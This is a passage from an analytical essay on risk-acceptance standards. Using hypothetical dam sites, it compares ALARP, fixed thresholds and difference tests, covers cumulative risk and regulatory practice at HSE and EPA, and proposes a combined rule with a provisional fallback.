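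When an assessor compares a policy with the safest one, ALARP works like a difference test whose tolerance depends on cost. With k = 10 and these values, operators may leave an excess risk of 0.001 if removing it would cost more than £113,200. The largest excess they may leave is nearly 0.018 if removing it would cost £2 million, and less than 0.0001 if it would cost £10,000. ALARP is therefore stricter than a fixed ε when removing the excess is cheap and laxer when it is expensive.

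This seems better than a fixed ε in principle, but it is harder to apply, because the operators usually know the costs and the regulator doesn't. HSE reduces the problem by placing the burden of proof on the operators, who have to adopt a measure unless they can show gross disproportion. It also won't accept a cost-benefit calculation as the only argument, or as a reason to depart from established good practice. If full release were the recognised good practice for dams like Site A, the operators would have to adopt it or show that another method was at least as effective, and they couldn't use the ratio of 353 to justify doing less.

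ALARP also lets an expensive policy such as evacuation stay on the list, because the operator can argue openly that its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it would remove.

### Accepting options and ignoring small risks

The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff and his colleagues gave the best-known argument against universal thresholds in *Acceptable Risk* (1981). They argued that people accept options, which have costs and benefits as well as risks, rather than risks alone. Somebody may sensibly agree to an operation with a 5% chance of death if the disease is worse, and refuse a food colouring that carries a one-in-a-million risk and does nothing for her. If they are right, no level of risk is acceptable in itself, and we can't judge whether a risk of 0.01 is acceptable for a dam until we know the alternatives.

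This supports comparing R with V, and it supports ALARP even more, since ALARP also includes cost. But the argument works best when the same person chooses the option and bears its risk. At the dams, the operators choose how much risk of drowning the residents bear. A threshold limits the options one person may accept on another's behalf, and the residents can reasonably want such a limit even if they would take larger risks for themselves.

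There is also the practical reply that a regulator with thousands of sites can't study every option at each one, so she may need a fixed number to find the cases that deserve attention. *Risk criteria* (2017), by the risk-management company DNV, acknowledges that such numbers ultimately represent an organisation's own judgement, which technical advice can guide but not determine. A regulator can still use a number that rests on judgement, but she has good reason to publish the argument for it.

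The philosopher Kristin Shrader-Frechette criticises the opposite habit of disregarding a risk because its probability is small. In *Risk and Rationality* (1991) and other work, she argues that any cut-off involves an ethical judgement, which experts shouldn't present as purely scientific. A small probability can also mean many deaths. If 60 million people each face a one-in-a-million risk of death every year, about 60 will die every year. Many exposures that each look trivial can also be serious together.

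One reply is that regulators have limited time, and working on a one-in-a-million risk leaves less of it for a one-in-a-thousand risk. This justifies dealing with small risks last, but it doesn't justify telling the victims that the risks didn't matter. HSE's approach is a better answer because it still requires an operator to remove a very small risk when doing so is cheap.

Shrader-Frechette's objection applies to the difference test too, since ε is also a small probability that somebody has decided to disregard. The objection is stronger there in one respect, because all of the excess risk is avoidable, while some of the risk below a threshold may not be. The usual defence is that removing the last of the excess would be too great a burden, and a writer who relies on that defence should have some idea of how great the burden is.

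Accumulation affects both kinds of standard equally. If a country has 100 independent dams, each exactly at the threshold of 0.01, the chance of at least one deadly flood in a season is about 63%. If V is 0 at all 100 and each has an excess of 0.001, the chance is about 10%, as it was for the series of 100 decisions, and it would reach 63% with about a thousand dams. A person who faces 100 separate one-in-a-million risks a year has a total risk of about 1 in 10,000, which is HSE's upper limit for the public, although each risk is broadly acceptable on its own.

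Regulators have some ways to prevent this. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has to add up a person's exposure to a pesticide from food, water and home use before it sets a limit. HSE applies its limit for large accidents to all the units one company controls at a location combined, so a company can't meet it by dividing a dangerous plant into separately assessed parts.

A company can also set a limit on its total risk and divide it among its facilities. Lewis gives the example of a company that decides it could not survive an accident with ten or more deaths more often than once every ten years. If it has 30 facilities and divides the limit equally, each may have such an accident at most once every 300 years. The company could give larger facilities a larger share, but Lewis warns that managers might misuse this to keep a dangerous facility within its limit.

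None of these totals covers every risk, because each regulator counts only the hazards it oversees. A dam regulator doesn't count pesticides, for example, but it can at least set one threshold for each resident's total risk from all the dams it regulates, alongside each operator's account of excess risk.

### A combined rule

Since each test has a defect that the other can correct, a standard should normally include both. When V is at or below τ, a policy passes if

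R ≤ the smaller of τ and V + ε

At Sites A and B, V + ε is the smaller of the two, so the verdicts there are those of the difference test.

Cost can justify an exception to the second part of the rule but not the first. Operators who exceed V + ε should be able to keep their policy if R is at or below τ and they show that every safer policy has a grossly disproportionate cost. The operators who want to raise the water at Site B have an excess of 0.005. With k = 10 and five deaths per flood, the cost of full release would be grossly disproportionate if it were more than £566,000, assuming the policies in between are also too expensive. At Site A, cost cannot justify holding the water, because the risk of 0.02 is above the threshold.

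The operators' notice should record any such exception. If they keep the higher water level at Site B, the notice should state the avoidable risk of 0.005 and what removing that risk would have cost.

Britain's asbestos rules already have this structure. They set a control limit on exposure and also require employers to reduce exposure below it as far as is reasonably practicable. HSE (2025) decided to keep the existing limit after an evidence review found that lowering it alone was unlikely to improve health much, and that training, competence, discipline on site and enforcement mattered more. Industry experts told HSE that employers already plan most asbestos work to stay well below the limit. In an industry like this, the duty to go below the limit probably accounts for most of the reduction in exposure, while the limit itself guards against the worst cases.

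### When no policy meets the threshold

No policy passes the combined rule when V is above τ, so the rule needs a separate instruction for that case. The first check is whether the list of policies includes stopping the activity. If stopping would bring the risk below τ, then including it puts V below τ, and the rule forbids the activity. For example, a factory's safest process may still kill one worker in a hundred every year, but the owner can close the factory.

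Closure doesn't always remove the danger. HSE says it will consider a ban when no control measure can make a risk tolerable, but that a ban is an incomplete solution if the hazard is already widespread. Banning asbestos doesn't remove it from old buildings, so someone still has to remove it before demolition. A failing dam likewise remains above the town even if its operator goes out of business. HSE also allows emergency services to enter the intolerable region briefly to save lives when keeping to the limit could lead to more deaths than exceeding it.

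In cases like these, the difference test should apply on its own, as a provisional rule:

R ≤ V + ε

At Site C, full and partial release then pass provisionally, and holding the water fails. The exception for cost should not apply, because the residents already face more risk than anyone has a right to impose on them. HSE's approach also gives cost less weight as the risk grows, but it does not go this far.

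A provisional pass must have consequences for somebody, or the operators could keep releasing water forever while nobody fixed the dam. Who faces those consequences depends on whose options we consider. If the operators can't order an evacuation, their V is 0.3 and they have done what they can. A government that can evacuate the town has a V of 0.001, well below the threshold. It therefore can't use the provisional rule, and it fails the standard every season it leaves the residents in place.

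The provisional rule also gives operators a small incentive to exaggerate. If V is 0.01, the combined rule allows a risk of 0.01 and only the safest policy passes. If V is 0.0101, the provisional rule allows 0.0111. Operators near the threshold could therefore gain up to ε of extra allowed risk by slightly overstating their dam's danger. The regulator could remove the incentive by accepting only the safest policy whenever V is above τ, but her flood model probably can't distinguish that policy from one that is 0.0005 worse. A better solution would be to have someone other than the operators estimate V, and to make a provisional pass unpleasant to hold.

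The regulator can do that by publishing R, V and τ, stating that the risk is unacceptable even though the operators' choice is permitted, and setting a deadline for somebody to lower V. At Site C, the government might have three years to rebuild the dam or move the town. Until it does, the operators should still have to choose full or partial release, because a missed deadline doesn't make holding the water any safer.
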